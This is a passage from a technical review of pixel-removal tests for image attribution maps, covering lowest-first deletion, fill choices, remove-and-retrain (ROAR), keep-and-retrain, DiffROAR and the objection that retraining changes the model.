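If lowest-first removal favours maps that leave the image undisturbed, a map might score well without using any information about the model. Tomsett and colleagues included a map of this kind in their experiments on CIFAR-10. They made it with a Sobel filter, which finds edges by comparing neighbouring pixels, without using the network.

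The tests removed up to 100 of the 1,024 pixels in each image. In the lowest-first test, the edge detector and deep Taylor decomposition (a relative of LRP) scored best, whether the removed pixels were filled with the mean colour or with random colours. SHAP came third, and the gradient multiplied by the pixel value came last. These last two methods had led the highest-first test, so the ranking nearly reversed between the two tests.

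Tomsett and colleagues offer two explanations. The first is that an edge detector gives low scores to large areas of uniform colour, and painting the mean colour over a patch of sky removes little that the network needs. The second concerns negative scores, which SHAP and the gradient-times-input map both have. Both maps did worse than random order in the lowest-first test, but the network was more than 99% confident about 59% of the images. When the probability of a class is already close to 1, removing evidence against that class can barely raise it, so a map with negative scores can gain little from ranking that evidence correctly. Among the 1,600 images with a confidence of 80% or less, both maps did better than random.

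The edge detector's success shows that random order is easy to beat. Random order scatters the removals, which disturbs the image so much that any map that ranks large smooth areas lowest has an advantage. The edge detector's maps could still be right, since a network may well rely on edges.

This matters for the FullGrad result because FullGrad adds up enlarged maps from the inner layers, so its maps tend to be smoother than a plain gradient. Smoothness cannot fully explain the result, because FullGrad also beat Grad-CAM, whose maps are even smoother.

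### Maps borrowed from other images

A better control would disturb the image in the same way as the map being tested but carry no information about that image. *Measuring and improving the quality of visual explanations* (Grabska-Barwińska, 2020) uses the same attribution method's maps for other images as this control. These maps have the same typical grain and spread of values as the real one, so they should create a similar pattern of edges, but in the wrong places.

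The measure is also different. Instead of following the output over a fixed number of steps, Grabska-Barwińska kept removing pixels until the network changed its classification, and recorded the share of the image's signal lost by then:

$$e(x, s) = 1 - \frac{\lVert x_s \rVert}{\lVert x \rVert}$$

Here $x_s$ is the image after removal in the order given by the map $s$, and the bars stand for the square root of the sum of the squared pixel values. In lowest-first removal a higher value is better, because a good map lets the tester take away more of the image before the network changes its answer. Subtracting the value for a borrowed map $\xi$ gives the corrected score:

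$$\delta e = e(x, s) - e(x, \xi)$$

Without the correction, how much the methods differed depended on the order of removal. In VGG-16, removing about 4% of the signal highest-first changed the classification, whichever method had made the map. This supports the premise that highest-first removal can make all maps look alike. In the lowest-first order, the classification did not change until 20% to 40% of the signal was gone, and the methods differed clearly.

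After the correction, the two orders ranked the methods similarly, but the difference between real and borrowed maps was about twice as large in the lowest-first order. With one of the better methods in that order, 15% more signal could be removed before the classification changed when using a real map instead of a borrowed one. In the highest-first order, the real map changed the classification after removing 8% less signal.

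Testing with maps borrowed from other images also measured the effect of the artifacts separately. Removing features in the order given by a smooth map disturbed the networks less than following a fine-grained one, even when the map belonged to the wrong image. Grabska-Barwińska obtained the smoothest maps by adding up several layers of the network, as FullGrad also does. Part of the advantage of such maps in an uncorrected lowest-first test therefore comes from their smoothness and is unrelated to the image.

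Subtracting one order's result from the other's doesn't remove the problem either. The difference averages zero for random rankings, but Grabska-Barwińska found that for borrowed maps it was not zero and varied from layer to layer. Unlike a random ranking, a borrowed map usually has its high scores in clumps. Photographers tend to put their subject near the middle, so these clumps may often land on the object in the new picture too. If so, some borrowed maps will be partly right, which makes the control somewhat strict.

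### The far end of the curve

Lowest-first removal delays the loss of important pixels, but the image still moves away from the training data as more pixels are removed. A photograph with 90% of its pixels blackened is an unusual input whichever pixels were removed first. *Back to the Baseline* (Picard, Boissin and colleagues, December 2025) measured how much this affects the scores. The study used more than fifteen attribution methods and eleven fills, including noise, single colours, local averages and fills that preserve some of the image's frequencies.

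For a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, the deletion test's ranking of the attribution methods changed greatly with the fill. The ranking from the insertion test, the counterpart of lowest-first removal, was much more stable. This seems to favor lowest-first removal.

Picard and colleagues suggest instead that the insertion ranking is stable because the test favors whichever map brings the image back near the training data in the fewest steps. At each step, they used the network's internal features to measure how far the altered image was from the nearest training image. An average of 80% of the insertion score came from images far outside the training data, while most of the deletion score came from images still close to it.

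The shape of the curves makes this difference almost unavoidable. With a good map, most of the area under the highest-first curve comes from images that are nearly intact, while much of the area under the lowest-first curve comes from images that are mostly fill. The better the map, the more its lowest-first score depends on how the network handles images unlike those it was trained on.

*Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) prefers deletion to insertion for a similar reason: deletion starts from the original image and tests the model on images close to it. But a lowest-first test also starts from the original image. If the tester stops after removing 10% of the pixels, the image is still largely intact, whereas in an insertion test stopped after 10%, the image is still almost entirely fill. The two tests are equivalent only over complete curves, but stopping early leaves the rest of the ranking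 untested.

### Changing the fill reverses the winner

Picard and colleagues prove that which map scores best can depend on the fill, even for a linear model, whose output is a weighted sum of the pixels. Setting a pixel $x_i$ with weight $w_i$ to zero changes the output by $|w_i x_i|$, so methods that account for the pixel's value, such as Integrated Gradients with a black baseline, give the best ranking. If the tester adds random noise to the pixel instead, the expected change depends on $w_i$ alone, and the plain gradient and SmoothGrad give the best ranking. The same methods are best for insertion, so changing the order of removal does not remove the dependence on the fill.

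For deep networks, Brunke and colleagues showed such a reversal on individual photographs. They compared a RISE map with a Grad-CAM map on ResNet-50, removing every pixel one at a time. On photographs of flamingos, changing the fill from a strong blur to the constant colour that the network's preprocessing turns into zero reversed the ranking of the two methods in the highest-first test. They report that the ranking also depends on the fill in lowest-first removal.

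The ranking of the methods also depended on the order of removal. With the blurred fill, RISE did better than Grad-CAM when the features rated most important were removed first, and worse when those rated least important were removed first. In the most-important-first test, RISE scored higher with the blur than with the constant colour it had used to make the map, so a map doesn't always do best with the fill that its own method used. These examples show that the ranking can reverse, but not how often it does.

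In 2024, Blücher and colleagues proposed the symmetric relevance gain, which combines the two orders to try to make the ranking independent of the fill. Picard and colleagues tested it with more methods and fills and found that the ranking still changed somewhat. They propose computing a fill for each network by searching for an image that brings the features in its next-to-last layer as close to zero as possible. This fill removed information more effectively than the usual ones while staying closer to the training data. Their approach also helps explain why the network assigned a class with high confidence to most images made entirely of an ordinary fill.

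### Reliability from one image to the next

Published scores are usually averages over thousands of images, but a doctor who reads a heatmap wants to know whether to trust that particular map. Tomsett and colleagues asked whether the tests rank the methods in the same way on every image. They borrowed a statistic from psychology, Krippendorff's alpha, which measures how far several raters agree:

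$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

$D_o$ is the disagreement observed and $D_e$ is the disagreement that chance would produce. Each image played the part of a rater and ranked the attribution methods by their scores. An alpha of 1 means that all images give the same ranking, and 0 means that they agree no more than chance. Researchers often treat values below 0.65 as unreliable. After 100 removals, Tomsett and colleagues obtained these values:

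| Fill | Edge detector included | Highest-first | Lowest-first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean colour | Yes | 0.48 | 0.24 |
| Random colours | Yes | 0.22 | 0.28 |
| Mean colour | No | 0.37 | 0.23 |
| Random colours | No | 0.13 | 0.28 |

The largest value, 0.48, is well below the threshold, and it is partly due to the edge detector, which ranked near the bottom on many images. Removing the least important features first is more consistent than the opposite order when random colours replace them, but less consistent when the mean colour does. Reversing the order therefore does not make the test reliable for single images.

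The results of Tomsett and colleagues also suggest that the network's output falls more easily on some images than on others. For each method, they correlated the average fall in the output under the two orders across images. The correlation would be negative if a map that did well in one order also did well in the other. All five correlations were positive, from 0.11 for the edge detector to 0.77 for SHAP. So the SHAP map tended to do badly in one test on the images where it did well in the other. Photographs of frogs, for example, generally had better highest-first scores and worse lowest-first scores than other classes. The most likely reason is that the network's confidence in a frog falls easily, whichever pixels the tester removes.

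Tomsett and colleagues used one small network and present their results as an example of what can go wrong, not as a general law. Brunke and colleagues add that the random fill differed from run to run and that the test stopped after 100 steps. The varying fill doesn't explain the low values for the mean colour, which is the same in every run. Stopping early could explain them only if the later steps would have brought the images into agreement.

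### Which output to record

A classifier first computes a raw score for each class, the logit, and then converts the logits $f_i(x)$ into probabilities with the softmax function:

$$p(i \mid x) = \frac{e^{f_i(x)}}{\sum_j e^{f_j(x)}}$$

Some removal tests record the logit and others the probability. *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability* (Srinivas and Fleuret, 2020) argues that the logit is the wrong choice, whether the most or the least important features are removed first.

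Adding the same number to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. Suppose a network has two classes with logits of 5 and 2, which gives the first class a probability of about 95%. If removing some pixels lowers the logits to 4 and 1, a test that uses the first class's logit measures a drop of 1, even though the probability is still about 95%.

To explain what the change in the logit does measure, Srinivas and Fleuret treat the classifier as if it also described how images are distributed. They define a joint density of images and classes, with a constant $Z$ that makes the total equal 1:

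$$p(x, i) = \frac{e^{f_i(x)}}{Z}$$

Dividing this by the sum over all classes gives back the softmax probabilities, so the definition is consistent with the classifier. For an altered image $x'$, the constant cancels, and so does the overall probability of the class:

$$f_i(x') - f_i(x) = \log \frac{p(x' \mid i)}{p(x \mid i)}$$

The change in the logit is thus the logarithm of a density ratio, which compares how typical of class $i$ the altered and original images are under the network's implied density. A test on logits may give a map a high score for producing typical-looking images, even if the map shows little about what separates one class from another.

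The implied density can also be badly wrong for real images. In an experiment with CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in a hundred classes, a standard network assigned noisy images a higher density than real ones. An artifact can therefore raise a logit as well as lower it. Srinivas and Fleuret recommend recording the probability or accuracy instead of the logit. This avoids the ambiguity of logits, but the altered image is just as unfamiliar to the network, and probabilities are again capped at 1.

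Srinivas and Fleuret followed their own advice in a new lowest-first test on CIFAR-100, filling removed pixels with each image's mean colour and measuring accuracy. They trained some networks to have smaller gradients or a more realistic implied density, then used those networks' gradient maps to choose which pixels to remove from the standard network's inputs. These maps did better than the standard network's own, which is hard to reconcile with a simple reading of the test. Srinivas and Fleuret conclude that the training produces more explanatory gradients. But the gradients may instead have been less noisy and so disturbed the image less, as Grabska-Barwińska's smooth maps did. A control with maps from other images could help distinguish the two explanations.

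### Searching for the best possible score

Researchers often judge a removal test by whether it ranks a few familiar methods consistently. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, for example, supported its gentler fill by showing that the two removal orders agreed more closely. Wang and Wang (2024), in *Benchmarking Deletion Metrics with the Principled Explanations*, object that this is circular because it uses the methods under test to validate the test. The conclusion also depends on which methods the researcher picks. In Wang and Wang's examples, the choice of fill made a large difference for plain gradients and Integrated Gradients, but a much smaller one for Grad-CAM.

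Wang and Wang optimise the score directly instead of using an existing attribution method. The area under a removal curve depends only on the order of the features, so finding the best possible map means finding the best order. A grid of 7 by 7 patches has about $6 \times 10^{62}$ orders. They prove that finding the best one is NP-hard, so no known method can do it efficiently in every case. Their procedure, TRACE, looks for a nearly optimal order by repeatedly swapping two patches. Even a simpler version, which removes whichever patch has the best immediate effect at each step, scored far better than all the existing attribution methods they tried.

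Wang and Wang regard the resulting order as the principled explanation of how deletion affects a prediction. That is fair for a given fill, but the order does not necessarily rank the evidence, because the search uses only the output. If a black patch over one corner happens to confuse the network, a highest-first search will put that corner near the top, whatever the corner contains. A lowest-first search can likewise favour patches whose replacement happens to raise the output.

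Small patches allow finer distinctions but make the test much more vulnerable to artifacts. Larger patches greatly reduced the problem of unfamiliar images in their experiments, so patch size can matter as much as the order of removal.

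## Retraining after removal: remove-and-retrain and keep-and-retrain

Even when the least important features are removed first, the altered images still differ from the network's training data. In *Evaluating Feature Importance Estimates*, a 2018 workshop paper expanded for a conference in 2019, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues dealt with this mismatch by altering the training images too and training new networks on them. They called the test remove and retrain, or ROAR.

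### The procedure

1. Train a network on the original images. Hooker and colleagues used a ResNet-50.
2. Use this network to compute an attribution map for every image in the training set and the test set. The maps explain the logit of the class that the network predicts.
3. In every image, replace the highest-scored pixels, for example the top 10%, with the mean value of each colour channel.
4. Train new networks of the same design on the altered training images, starting from random weights, and measure their accuracy on the altered test images. Hooker and colleagues trained five networks each time and averaged the results.
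5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 for other shares of pixels (they used 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%) and for other attribution methods.

Lower accuracy is better, because it means that the removed pixels held information that the new networks could not find elsewhere. If $\xi_t(g)$ is the accuracy after removing a share $t$ of the pixels in the order given by method $g$, then the method beats random order $r$ when

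$$\xi_t(g) < \xi_t(r)$$

The second control is a Sobel filter, the edge detector that Tomsett and colleagues later used in their frozen-model test. Neither control uses the network's weights, so a method that does ought to beat both.

ROAR produces one accuracy for a whole dataset, so it cannot evaluate any single map. A frozen-model test at least produces a curve for each image, even if the curves are unreliable.

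The experiment covered 18 ways of scoring pixels and three collections of photographs: ImageNet (1.28 million training images), Food 101 (75,750) and Birdsnap (47,386). Each method required ten altered versions of each collection, five with the top pixels removed and five with only the top pixels kept. Five networks were trained on each of the resulting 540 datasets, for a total of 2,700 training runs.

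### A problem with a known answer

The 2019 version of the paper also includes a small artificial problem with a known correct ranking. The model is linear, and each example has 16 features, only 4 of which carry information about the label. The worst possible ranking puts the 12 uninformative features first. Without retraining, removing features in this order made accuracy fall quickly, so the worst ranking seemed to be a good one. With retraining, accuracy fell only after all 12 uninformative features, 75% of the total, had been removed.

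Removing uninformative features can lower a linear model's accuracy because the model can use one feature to cancel the noise in another. Suppose the label is the sign of $s$, which is 1 or −1, and $n$ is noise, which is 4 or −4. The model's inputs are three features, $a = s + n$, $b = n$ and $c = n$. It computes $a - \tfrac{1}{2}b - \tfrac{1}{2}c$, which equals $s$, so it is always right. If the tester replaces $c$ with its mean of 0, the output becomes $s + \tfrac{1}{2}n$. Its sign is now the sign of the noise, and accuracy drops to 50%. A retrained model can compute $a - b$ instead and is always right again.

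The original model relied on $c$, but the task can be solved without it. ROAR measures how important a feature is to the task rather than to the original model. Hooker and colleagues acknowledged that the networks they measured were not the ones they had set out to explain, but argued that the results are still meaningful because they are compared with removal in random order.

### Worse than random

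When Hooker and colleagues replaced a random 90% of the pixels in each ImageNet image, new networks trained on the altered images still reached 63.53% accuracy, compared with 0.5% for the original network without retraining. Much of the information in a photograph is evidently redundant, probably because neighbouring pixels resemble each other.

The table shows the accuracy, in percent, after removing the 90% of pixels that each method scored highest. SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad can be built on any attribution method, and here they are built on the plain gradient.

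| Order of removal | ImageNet | Food 101 | Birdsnap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (clean images) | 76.68 | 84.54 | 66.65 |
| Random | 63.53 | 68.37 | 38.12 |
| Sobel filter | 65.94 | 69.58 | 44.33 |
| Gradient | 66.75 | 78.36 | 56.08 |
| Integrated Gradients | 68.20 | 80.87 | 60.30 |
| Guided backpropagation | 70.38 | 75.69 | 59.76 |
| SmoothGrad-Squared | 11.09 | 8.34 | 12.40 |
| VarGrad | 10.41 | 15.69 | 9.23 |

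The gradient, Integrated Gradients and guided backpropagation all did worse than both random order and the edge detector. On Birdsnap, removing the pixels that Integrated Gradients scored highest lowered accuracy by about 6 points, while removing the same number at random lowered it by more than 28. The new networks have learned to classify images with holes, so the larger drop from random removal is much harder to attribute to scattered holes confusing the network than it would be in a frozen-model test.

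The workshop paper reports that the three methods did worse than random order at every share of removed pixels. But in the full results, guided backpropagation beat random order on all three collections, by 0.4 to 1.6 points, when 10% of the pixels were removed. This advantage disappeared when 30% were removed.

Averaging noisy maps did not help by itself. Ordinary SmoothGrad averaged 15 maps per image, but after the 90% of pixels it scored highest were removed from Birdsnap images, the new networks still reached 65.02% accuracy, less than 2 points below their accuracy on clean images. SmoothGrad-Squared beat random order by a wide margin, and VarGrad did about as well. These two methods differ only by the square of the average of the noisy maps, so they should rank pixels almost identically when that average is close to zero.

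Hooker and colleagues also tried squaring a single map without adding noise, which ranks pixels in the same order as taking absolute values. All three basic methods then did slightly better than random order. Guided backpropagation gained most, about 8 points with 90% of the pixels removed. They concluded that the size of a score may be a better guide to a pixel's importance than the score's sign. But squaring alone produced only a small part of the improvement, and they did not explain the rest.

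### When the test fails by design

Hooker and colleagues named one kind of model for which ROAR is unsuitable, the decision stump, which classifies using a single feature. Suppose that features $A$ and $D$ are identical and each determines the label, while $B$ and $C$ are noise. A stump that uses $A$ gives no weight to $D$, so a correct map may rank the features $A, B, C, D$. After $A$ is removed, a retrained stump switches to $D$, and accuracy stays perfect until $D$, the last feature, is removed. A random order that removes $A$ and $D$ first will look better than the correct map.

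The remedy is to recompute the map after each round of retraining. This required too much computation for Hooker and colleagues at their scale, and they considered it unnecessary for deep networks, which allow every feature to contribute. According to the conference's summary of the reviews, their paper was "discussed extensively and controversially". The summary also includes a request to link the paper to the older literature on recursive feature elimination. That earlier procedure selects features by repeatedly training a model on the remaining features, recomputing their ranking and discarding the lowest-ranked ones.

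### Repetitions and the effect of coarse maps

Other researchers have reproduced the poor results. Cai and colleagues removed 90% of the pixels from three sets of small images, MNIST, CIFAR-10 and STL10, and used a different type of network for each. The gradient, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients did worse than a random ordering of the pixels on all three datasets. The ranking of the three methods varied, with Integrated Gradients best on STL10 and worst on MNIST.

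A reviewer of the paper by Hooker and colleagues suspected that the test might depend on the style of a map, since the two successful methods seemed to remove whole objects. The reviewer suggested trying a coarse method such as Grad-CAM. Khakzar and colleagues included Grad-CAM when they ran ROAR on CIFAR-10 and Birdsnap. They compared eight methods, removing five different shares of the pixels and training three networks for each share, which came to 120 networks per dataset. They left out ImageNet because it required too much computation. The gradient and Integrated Gradients again did poorly. Grad-CAM did well, as did their own PruneGrad and a variant that computes the map at an inner layer and enlarges it.

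The altered images suggest why only the enlarged variant beat Grad-CAM. Grad-CAM and the enlarged maps covered the object completely, but PruneGrad's finer maps left specks of it visible, and a new network could learn to recognise the object from these. A grainy map can therefore lose to a smooth one even if it locates the evidence equally well. In a frozen highest-first test, scattered holes in the image tend to help a map's score by disturbing the network. With retraining they can hurt it instead, and neither effect reflects how well the map locates the evidence.

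ROAR is still widely used. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) lists applications to images, text, graphs and time series, and in 2026 Sarpong and Commey still counted ROAR among the more defensible tests of faithfulness, although the computation it requires has mostly limited it to small experiments. For example, *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) used ROAR on CIFAR-10 to support a new version of Integrated Gradients. Removing half of the pixels in the order the new method ranked them reduced accuracy to about 30%, lower than with any competing method.

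*AGOP-IxG* (2026) adapted the test to tabular data, including a dataset of 30,000 credit card customers with 23 features. It averaged each method's scores over all rows to rank the columns, then replaced the top columns with their means in every row and retrained the model. The results are easier to interpret than those of the image version because every example loses the same features. But the test evaluates only the average ranking, in which errors in the explanations of individual customers may cancel out.

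### Keeping the top pixels

In an appendix, Hooker and colleagues reverse the experiment with keep and retrain (KAR), which removes the lowest-scored pixels first. KAR replaces all but the highest-scored pixels with the channel mean and trains new networks on the result, so *higher* accuracy is better. It measures how much information about the label the highest-scored pixels contain, while ROAR measures how much remains outside them.

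The same five shares apply. Keeping the top 10% is the counterpart of removing the top 90%, which leaves the bottom 10%, so the two results can be placed side by side. The accuracies for ImageNet were:

| Ranking | Top 10% kept (KAR) | Bottom 10% kept (ROAR) |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 63.60 | 63.53 |
| Sobel filter | 65.79 | 65.94 |
| Gradient | 67.63 | 66.75 |
| Integrated Gradients | 70.38 | 68.20 |
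| Guided backpropagation | 71.03 | 70.38 |
| SmoothGrad-Squared | 63.25 | 11.09 |
| VarGrad | 53.38 | 10.41 |

KAR nearly reverses the ranking of the methods. The three that failed ROAR are better than random order, while VarGrad, the best under ROAR, is 10 points worse than random. SmoothGrad-Squared is about level with it. Hooker and colleagues gave more weight to ROAR. They observed that accuracies under KAR fell within a very narrow range, called the test "a poor discriminator" and suggested that it is the easier task.

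The range is indeed narrow on ImageNet, where every method except VarGrad lies between about 62% and 71%. But the methods had little room to score higher, because a random tenth of the pixels already gives 63.60% and accuracy on clean images is only 13 points above that. Under ROAR, a good method has room to lower accuracy by more than 60 points. On Birdsnap, where random pixels are less sufficient, the spread under KAR is much wider. A random tenth gives 37.24%, the tenth chosen by VarGrad 55.03%, and the tenth chosen by Integrated Gradients 62.64%. The verdict fits KAR on ImageNet better than KAR in general, and Cai and colleagues later rejected it.

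The two columns also show that high accuracy on the bottom pixels doesn't imply low accuracy on the top ones. For guided backpropagation, the top and bottom tenths give nearly the same accuracy, and both do far better than a random tenth. A ranking with the informative pixels at both ends and the uninformative ones in the middle would produce this result.

### DiffROAR

Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021), in *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, combined the two halves in one score. They wanted to test the assumption behind gradient maps, that pixels with large gradients matter more to a prediction than pixels with small ones. For a share $k$ of the pixels, their score is

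$$\mathrm{DiffROAR}(k) = \mathrm{Acc}(\text{top } k) - \mathrm{Acc}(\text{bottom } k)$$

where each term is the accuracy of new networks trained and tested on images that retain only those pixels. A positive score supports the assumption, a negative one contradicts it, and a random ranking scores zero on average. The score is thus a counterpart, with retraining, of the area between the lowest-first and highest-first curves.

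ROAR measures how well the bottom pixels predict the label, since those remain after removal, not the top pixels as Shah and colleagues describe. Their complaint that one half is not enough still holds, as the ImageNet figures show. The difference between the columns in the table above is 0.9 for the gradient and 2.2 for Integrated Gradients, compared with 52 for SmoothGrad-Squared and 43 for VarGrad. By this measure, the basic methods are close to random rather than worse than random.

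The experiments used four sets of images: SVHN (house numbers), Fashion MNIST (items of clothing), CIFAR-10 and ImageNet-10, which groups 80,000 ImageNet pictures into ten broad classes. Shah and colleagues ranked pixels by the absolute size of the gradient, kept a share of them, from 5% upwards, and set the rest to zero. They averaged results over five runs. They also compared ordinary networks with adversarially trained ones, which learn from images altered slightly to mislead them.

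Results for ordinary networks were mixed. A simple network with two hidden layers scored above zero on SVHN, but the same design did no better than random on Fashion MNIST. The ResNets trained on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet-10 scored below zero when fewer than about 40% of the pixels remained, meaning that new networks learned more from the pixels with the smallest gradients than from those with the largest.

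With adversarial training, however, the networks' gradients scored above zero on all four datasets, and the scores rose with the size of the alterations used in training. On SVHN, with 10% of the pixels kept, these networks scored 10 to 30 points higher than ordinary ones. On CIFAR-10, with three other network designs and 20% of the pixels kept, ordinary training gave scores of about −5, 2 and 1, while one form of adversarial training gave roughly 15.

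Changing the learning rate and other training settings made little difference to these findings, and neither did replacing the zeros with random noise on CIFAR-10. When Shah and colleagues computed the score without retraining, the ResNets showed the same contrast between ordinary and adversarial training, but the simpler networks now had positive scores under both. The researchers attribute this inconsistency to distribution shift. That is a reasonable guess, but it doesn't settle which result better describes the original networks.

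Shah and colleagues concede that the score, like ROAR, relies on the assumption that retrained networks learn the same features as the original. The score is also useless when every feature carries the same information. For example, if all the features of an input are positive in one class and negative in the other, any selection of them predicts the label perfectly, so every map scores zero.

### Checking the result without retraining

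Because of the assumption about retrained networks, Shah and colleagues also built a dataset, BlockMNIST, in which they knew which pixels mattered. Each image consists of two squares, one above the other, in random order. One square contains a handwritten 0 or 1, which determines the class, and the other contains a pattern of lines that is the same for both classes.

Networks classified 99.99% of these images correctly, and blanking out the pattern almost never changed a prediction. The gradients of ordinary networks still highlighted both the pattern and the digit, while those of adversarially trained networks highlighted only the digit. When Shah and colleagues put the digit on top in every image, the ordinary networks' gradients also highlighted only the digit. They call the problem feature leakage, meaning that the gradient for one image also marks places where the evidence appears in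 other images.

They proved that this can happen in a simplified version of the data. Each example is a row of blocks, with the evidence in one block chosen at random from the first half. The second half contains only noise. They showed that a very wide network with one hidden layer can separate the classes with the largest possible margin and have a gradient that is equally large in every block of the first half and zero in the second. This gradient identifies the blocks where evidence can occur, but not the block that contains it in a given example.

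The problem also affects methods other than plain gradients. In Shah and colleagues' experiments with ordinary networks, the pattern was also highlighted by Integrated Gradients, LRP, guided backpropagation, SmoothGrad and a method that covers patches of the image. *Regulating Model Reliance on Non-Robust Features by Smoothing Input Marginal Density* (2024) reproduced the leakage with Integrated Gradients and found that training on adversarial examples substantially reduced it.

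Leakage plausibly explains the weak DiffROAR scores, since objects in photographs also appear in different places, but it doesn't fully explain the negative ones. If gradients marked informative and uninformative places equally, the top and bottom pixels should be about equally useful and the score near zero. Something else must make the pixels with small gradients *more* useful to a new network.

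One could also dispute whether the highlighted pattern is an error. Drawing a digit over it might well change the prediction, so the network may really be sensitive to those pixels. Shah and colleagues accept that the effect seems natural in hindsight, but they object that a person who sees the lines highlighted will conclude that the lines themselves influenced the prediction, which they almost never did on BlockMNIST.

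## The objection that retraining changes the model along with the data

Critics of removal tests make two complaints that are easy to confuse. One is distribution shift, which Cai and colleagues call a major concern about frozen-model tests. The other is about retraining. ROAR trains a new network on the altered images, so that network's accuracy measures what a network can still learn from them, which may differ from what the original network used.

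The accuracies that Hooker and colleagues measured after removing a random 90% of the pixels from ImageNet show where each test stands.

| | Clean images | Altered images |
|---|---|---|
| Original network | 76.68% (what the map explains) | 0.5% (frozen-model test) |
| New network | Neither test uses this | 63.53% (ROAR) |

ROAR departs further from the situation that the map explains than a frozen-model test, which changes only the data, because ROAR also changes the network.

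### The objection, premise by premise

Srinivas and Fleuret raised the second complaint in the same 2019 paper that proposed removing the lowest-scored pixels first. They wrote that retraining can make a model focus on "parts of the input it had previously ignored", in which case the result no longer explains the original model. They added that the new model has extra cues, "such as the positions of missing pixels". Spelled out, the argument has three premises and a conclusion:

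1. A map is faithful if its ranking reflects what the original network uses.
2. Once the tester has computed the maps, the original network plays no further part in ROAR. A map can affect the result only through the pixels it removes.
3. The new network starts from random weights and learns whatever in the altered images predicts the label. This may include evidence that the original network ignored, and cues that the removal created.
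4. Two maps that leave equally useful images behind will therefore get the same accuracy, even if only one of them is faithful.

The definition of faithfulness is open to dispute. One reviewer of the paper by Hooker and colleagues interpreted it as taking a different view, in which important information is whatever a classifier can use to predict the correct label. On that view, ROAR measures the right thing, but its results describe the dataset and the type of network rather than one trained network.

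The claim that the original network plays no further part describes the procedure. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* makes the same point with a causal diagram, in which the network and the attribution method influence the altered image only through the map.

The objection is only that new networks may rely on different evidence, and how often they do is an empirical question. To investigate it, the same reviewer suggested training two identical networks from different random seeds, then checking how similar their maps are and whether they agree on the last 10% of important pixels. Poor agreement would weaken the case for ROAR, because it would mean that even two networks trained on the same clean images differ in what they use, or at least in what their maps show. Good agreement would help ROAR less, because the networks it trains are never given clean images.

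Srinivas and Fleuret used ROAR anyway. With a nine-layer network on CIFAR-100, removing the pixels that FullGrad scored highest lowered accuracy more than removing those chosen by Grad-CAM, the plain gradient, Integrated Gradients or SmoothGrad-Squared. They called the test approximate and concluded that FullGrad identifies important pixels "in the image". That wording is accurate because the experiment supports a claim about the image more directly than one about the network.

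### Loss and recovery

The difference between the two kinds of test can be written as a sum. Let $f$ be the original network and $f_t$ the new network trained after removing a share $t$ of the pixels. Let $D$ be the clean test images, $D_t$ the altered ones, and $A$ the accuracy of a network on a set of images. The fall that ROAR reports is then

$$A(f,D) - A(f_t,D_t) = \underbrace{\big[A(f,D) - A(f,D_t)\big]}_{\text{loss}} - \underbrace{\big[A(f_t,D_t) - A(f,D_t)\big]}_{\text{recovery}}$$

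For random removal on ImageNet, the loss is 76.2 points and the recovery is 63.0, which leaves a fall of 13.2.

A frozen-model test measures how much accuracy the model loses when features are removed. This loss combines the effects of missing evidence and of unfamiliar gaps in the input, which is the old complaint about distribution shift.

The recovery also has more than one cause. The new network learns that the mean colour marks removed pixels, which is the correction Hooker and colleagues wanted. But it may also learn to use evidence that the original network ignored, or to treat the positions of the holes as clues. Random holes give no clues, because their positions have nothing to do with the picture. Even with random holes, though, a network that sees only a tenth of the pixels may have to work quite differently from one that sees them all, for example by guessing the missing colours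 from the surviving ones. Nobody can tell from these figures how much of the 63 points comes from getting used to the fill and how much from new ways of solving the task.

Retraining may do more than cancel the damage from unfamiliar holes. If the new network also gains accuracy in other ways, subtracting the full recovery from the loss understates the evidence that the original network lost, which can make a faithful map look poor.

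The three-feature model from the previous section is an example of this. The original model used $c$ to cancel noise and loses 50 points when $c$ is removed. Retraining recovers all 50, so ROAR measures no drop.

### The answer key in the artificial problem

The same issue affects the artificial problem that Hooker and colleagues used to validate ROAR. They generated each example as

$$\mathbf{x} = \frac{\mathbf{a}z}{10} + \mathbf{d}\eta + \frac{\boldsymbol{\epsilon}}{10}$$

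The label depends on whether $z$ is positive. Only the first 4 of the 16 entries of $\mathbf{a}$ are nonzero, so only those features carry the signal. The noise $\eta$ enters all 16 features, with strengths given by $\mathbf{d}$, and is typically about ten times as strong as the signal. Each feature also has a little noise of its own, $\boldsymbol{\epsilon}$.

With enough data, a least-squares model for this problem has weights proportional to

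$$\mathbf{a} - \frac{\mathbf{a}\cdot\mathbf{d}}{\lVert\mathbf{d}\rVert^2 + 0.01}\,\mathbf{d}$$

For the 12 features without signal, the first term is zero but the second generally is not. As in the three-feature model, these features cancel shared noise, so removing them from the frozen model lowers its accuracy.

Hooker and colleagues treated this fall as an error in the frozen-model test, because their correct ranking puts the 12 features last. But their ranking is based on which features carry the signal in the data, and the model relies on the others too. The reversed ranking is probably still a poor description of the model, since the features with signal tend to have the largest weights, but it is less absurd than it seemed. ROAR agrees with their ranking because both depend on how much the features reveal about the label, so the agreement is weak evidence that ROAR measures faithfulness.

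### Two identical features

A smaller example separates the two questions completely. Suppose that each input has two features, $x_1$ and $x_2$, which both equal 1 for one class and −1 for the other. The model is $f(x) = x_1$, so it does not use $x_2$. The correct map ranks $x_1$ as more important than $x_2$, and the reversed map does the opposite. The tester removes one of the two features by setting it to 0.

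| Test | Correct map | Reversed map |
|---|---|---|
| Remove and retrain | 100% | 100% |
| Keep and retrain | 100% | 100% |
| Frozen model, highest-first | 50% | 100% |
| Frozen model, lowest-first | 100% | 50% |

A new model can learn the label from whichever feature remains, so neither remove and retrain nor keep and retrain can distinguish a perfect map from the worst possible one. More data or more training runs would not help, because the altered datasets differ only in which column is blank. Testing the frozen model distinguishes the two maps in both removal orders, because without $x_1$ the model outputs 0 and its accuracy falls to chance.

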